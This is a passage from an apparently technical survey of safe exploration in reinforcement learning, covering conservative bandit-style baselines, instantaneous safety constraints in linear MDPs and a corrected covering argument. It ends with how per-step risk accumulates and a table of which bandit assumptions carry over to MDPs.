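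The proof by Garcelon and colleagues assumes that the MDP is ergodic, so under any policy the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. No action is then irreversible, which excludes both the ditch and the crater. The bound also depends on the longest expected travel time between two states under the worst policy. If one policy moves between two rooms with probability 0.01 per step, this time is at least 100 steps, even if another policy makes the trip in one. The number of baseline steps may grow like √T, whereas for Conservative UCB it is constant up to logarithmic factors. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could avoid these drawbacks.

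In their simulation of a shop's stock, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The conservative learner met the floor throughout the first 15,000 steps, the period they checked, while the unconstrained learner often fell below it, especially for small α. The simulated learner kept re-evaluating its past policies with new data, which helps in practice, but the regret proof doesn't cover this.

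A reward floor for policies has the same weakness as one for arms. An agent with a large enough surplus may crash in one episode without breaking the constraint. The 2023 paper's episode-wise constraint stops the agent from using surplus from earlier episodes, but a good result in one part of an episode can still offset a bad one in another.

### Safe actions in linear MDPs

A limit on the cost of every step also carries over if the problem is linear. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a feature vector, and the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state are all linear in those features. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang extended the linear-bandit methods to this setting in 2021, and corrects an error in their regret proof.

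The safety test is the same as in linear bandits, with a limit τ on the cost of each action. The learner also knows one zero-cost action in every state. If the known action has a positive cost, the learner subtracts that cost from the limit. The argument about moving part of the way towards the best safe action still works, because the features also determine the next state. An action 80% of the way from the known safe action to the best one gives the same next-state probabilities as choosing the best one with probability 0.8 and the known one otherwise. The shortfall may now include later rewards, so the bonus for uncertainty about cost contains an extra factor of H.

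The assumptions behind this guarantee rule out the ice. If every state has a known safe action, no state is a dead end, and the learner can certify safety one step at a time. This assumption replaces SafeMDP's search for a way back, but it is demanding. For the Mars rover, someone would have to supply a safe move for every square on the map in advance. Roknilamouki and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without a known safe action in each state.

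### The error in the covering argument

The mistake concerned the estimates of future reward. To judge an action, the learner adds its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. That value comes from the same data, so the usual confidence bound, which needs a function chosen in advance, doesn't apply. The standard solution is to choose a finite list of functions, called a cover, such that every value function the learner might compute is close to one of them. The proof then makes the bound hold simultaneously for every function in the cover, and the logarithm of the cover's size enters the confidence radius.

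Without safety limits, a state's value is the highest estimated reward over a fixed set of actions. Changing every estimate by at most 0.01 changes this maximum by at most 0.01, so a cover for the estimates gives a cover for the values. The 2021 proof used this fact. But a safe learner takes the maximum over the actions it has certified as safe, and that set also depends on the data. Two learners with identical reward estimates can assign a state very different values if only one has certified a good action.

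Roknilamouki and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The available actions lie between 0 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 1, and an action's estimated reward is the action itself. In state s, where s is a whole number, action a has cost γsa. If the cost limit allows actions up to 0.67, the state's value is 0.67. If γ rises slightly and the limit allows only actions up to 0.66, the value drops to 1/3. The drop happens at a different γ in each state, so any sufficiently fine cover needs at least as many functions as there are states. With infinitely many states, the argument gives no bound.

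Star-convexity, which bandit learners need so that they can approach a distant action gradually, prevents these jumps. If the safety parameters change by a small amount Δ, every permitted action has a permitted counterpart at least τ/(τ + Δ) of the way from the known safe action. With Δ = 0.01, that fraction is 0.98 for a limit of 0.5 and 0.83 for a limit of 0.05, so a stricter limit requires a finer cover. The corrected regret over K episodes with d features is

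(1 + 1/τ)·Õ(√(log(1/τ)·d³H⁴K)).

The correction adds only a factor of √log(1/τ), which is about 1.5 for τ = 0.1. The error never affected safety, because the safety proof uses only the confidence ellipsoid for costs.

Many real action sets are not star-convex. A car approaching an intersection may be able to pass safely before another car or after it, but not in between. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues assume that all feature vectors within a small distance ε of the known safe action are available. They also assume that the learner can slightly scale back any action whose cost is within ι of the limit. Their algorithm first takes random actions at distance ε from the safe one, all of which are certain to be safe. Once it has enough data, small changes in the estimates no longer cause large jumps in value, and it can explore as before. The random phase keeps the cover small, whereas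 Safe-LUCB uses its random phase to certify the best action.

The theory requires a very long random phase. With four features, ε and ι of 0.1, noise of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a run of 20 million ten-step episodes, the formula requires about 11 million random episodes. In a driving simulation, 2,000 random episodes were enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, and the learner never broke its safety limit. That limit only required staying in the lane. A separately trained module removed the actions that would cause a collision, so the experiment doesn't show that the learner can discover collision risks safely.

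### Errors in a certificate and permitted risk

In SafeMDP, as in the bandit methods, δ covers the whole run, so a longer run doesn't necessarily make a certificate less reliable. If δ is 0.01, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever entering an unsafe state, whether it moves 100 times or a million. Crossing a certified square again adds no new chance of error, because the square's height stays the same.

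A permitted risk is different, because chance decides the outcome afresh at every step. If a policy may cause harm with probability 0.01 in each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of harm within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each step carries an independent 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm within 1,000 steps is 99.996%. To keep the total risk to 5% over 100 steps, the risk per step can be only about 0.05%. The arithmetic is the same in a bandit, but each harm may fall on a different patient, and the trial continues. A robot that must survive each step to take the next has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps at a 1% risk per step.

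The experiments often control risk in this weaker sense. Turchetta and colleagues describe each step beyond the known safe set as using up a "probability budget", and they fixed β at 2 to aim for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. The continuous version of Safe Stochastic Explorer also checks one arrival at a time. Its 6.8% failure rate works out to about one violation per 3,900 states explored, compared with one per 345 for the baseline. At the lower rate, a robot that explored 3,900 states would still have about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

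### What carries over

| Bandit assumption | Does it survive? | What must replace or support it |
|---|---|---|
| Any action is available in any round | No | A safe route to the state where the learner wants to act |
| Harm appears in the same round as the action | No | A certificate for where the action leads, including a way back |
| One known safe action | Not by itself | A safe starting set the agent can stay in, or a known safe action in every state |
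| Similar actions have similar costs | Yes, for immediate costs | Knowledge of the possible transitions, to cover later costs |
| Repeating an action gives the same distribution of results | Only from the same state | Episodes with a fixed starting state, or estimates for each state and action |
| Playing the default builds up the budget | Yes, over whole episodes | Without episodes, ergodicity and an allowance for recovery |
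| A star-convex action set gives √T regret | Yes, in linear MDPs | A cover that allows for the changing certified set; for other shapes, local assumptions and a random safe phase |
| Confidence bounds hold in every round with probability 1 − δ | Yes | Bounds on transitions as well, if they are unknown |
| A small risk in each round is acceptable | Rarely, if harm is irreversible | A limit on the chance of harm over the whole run |
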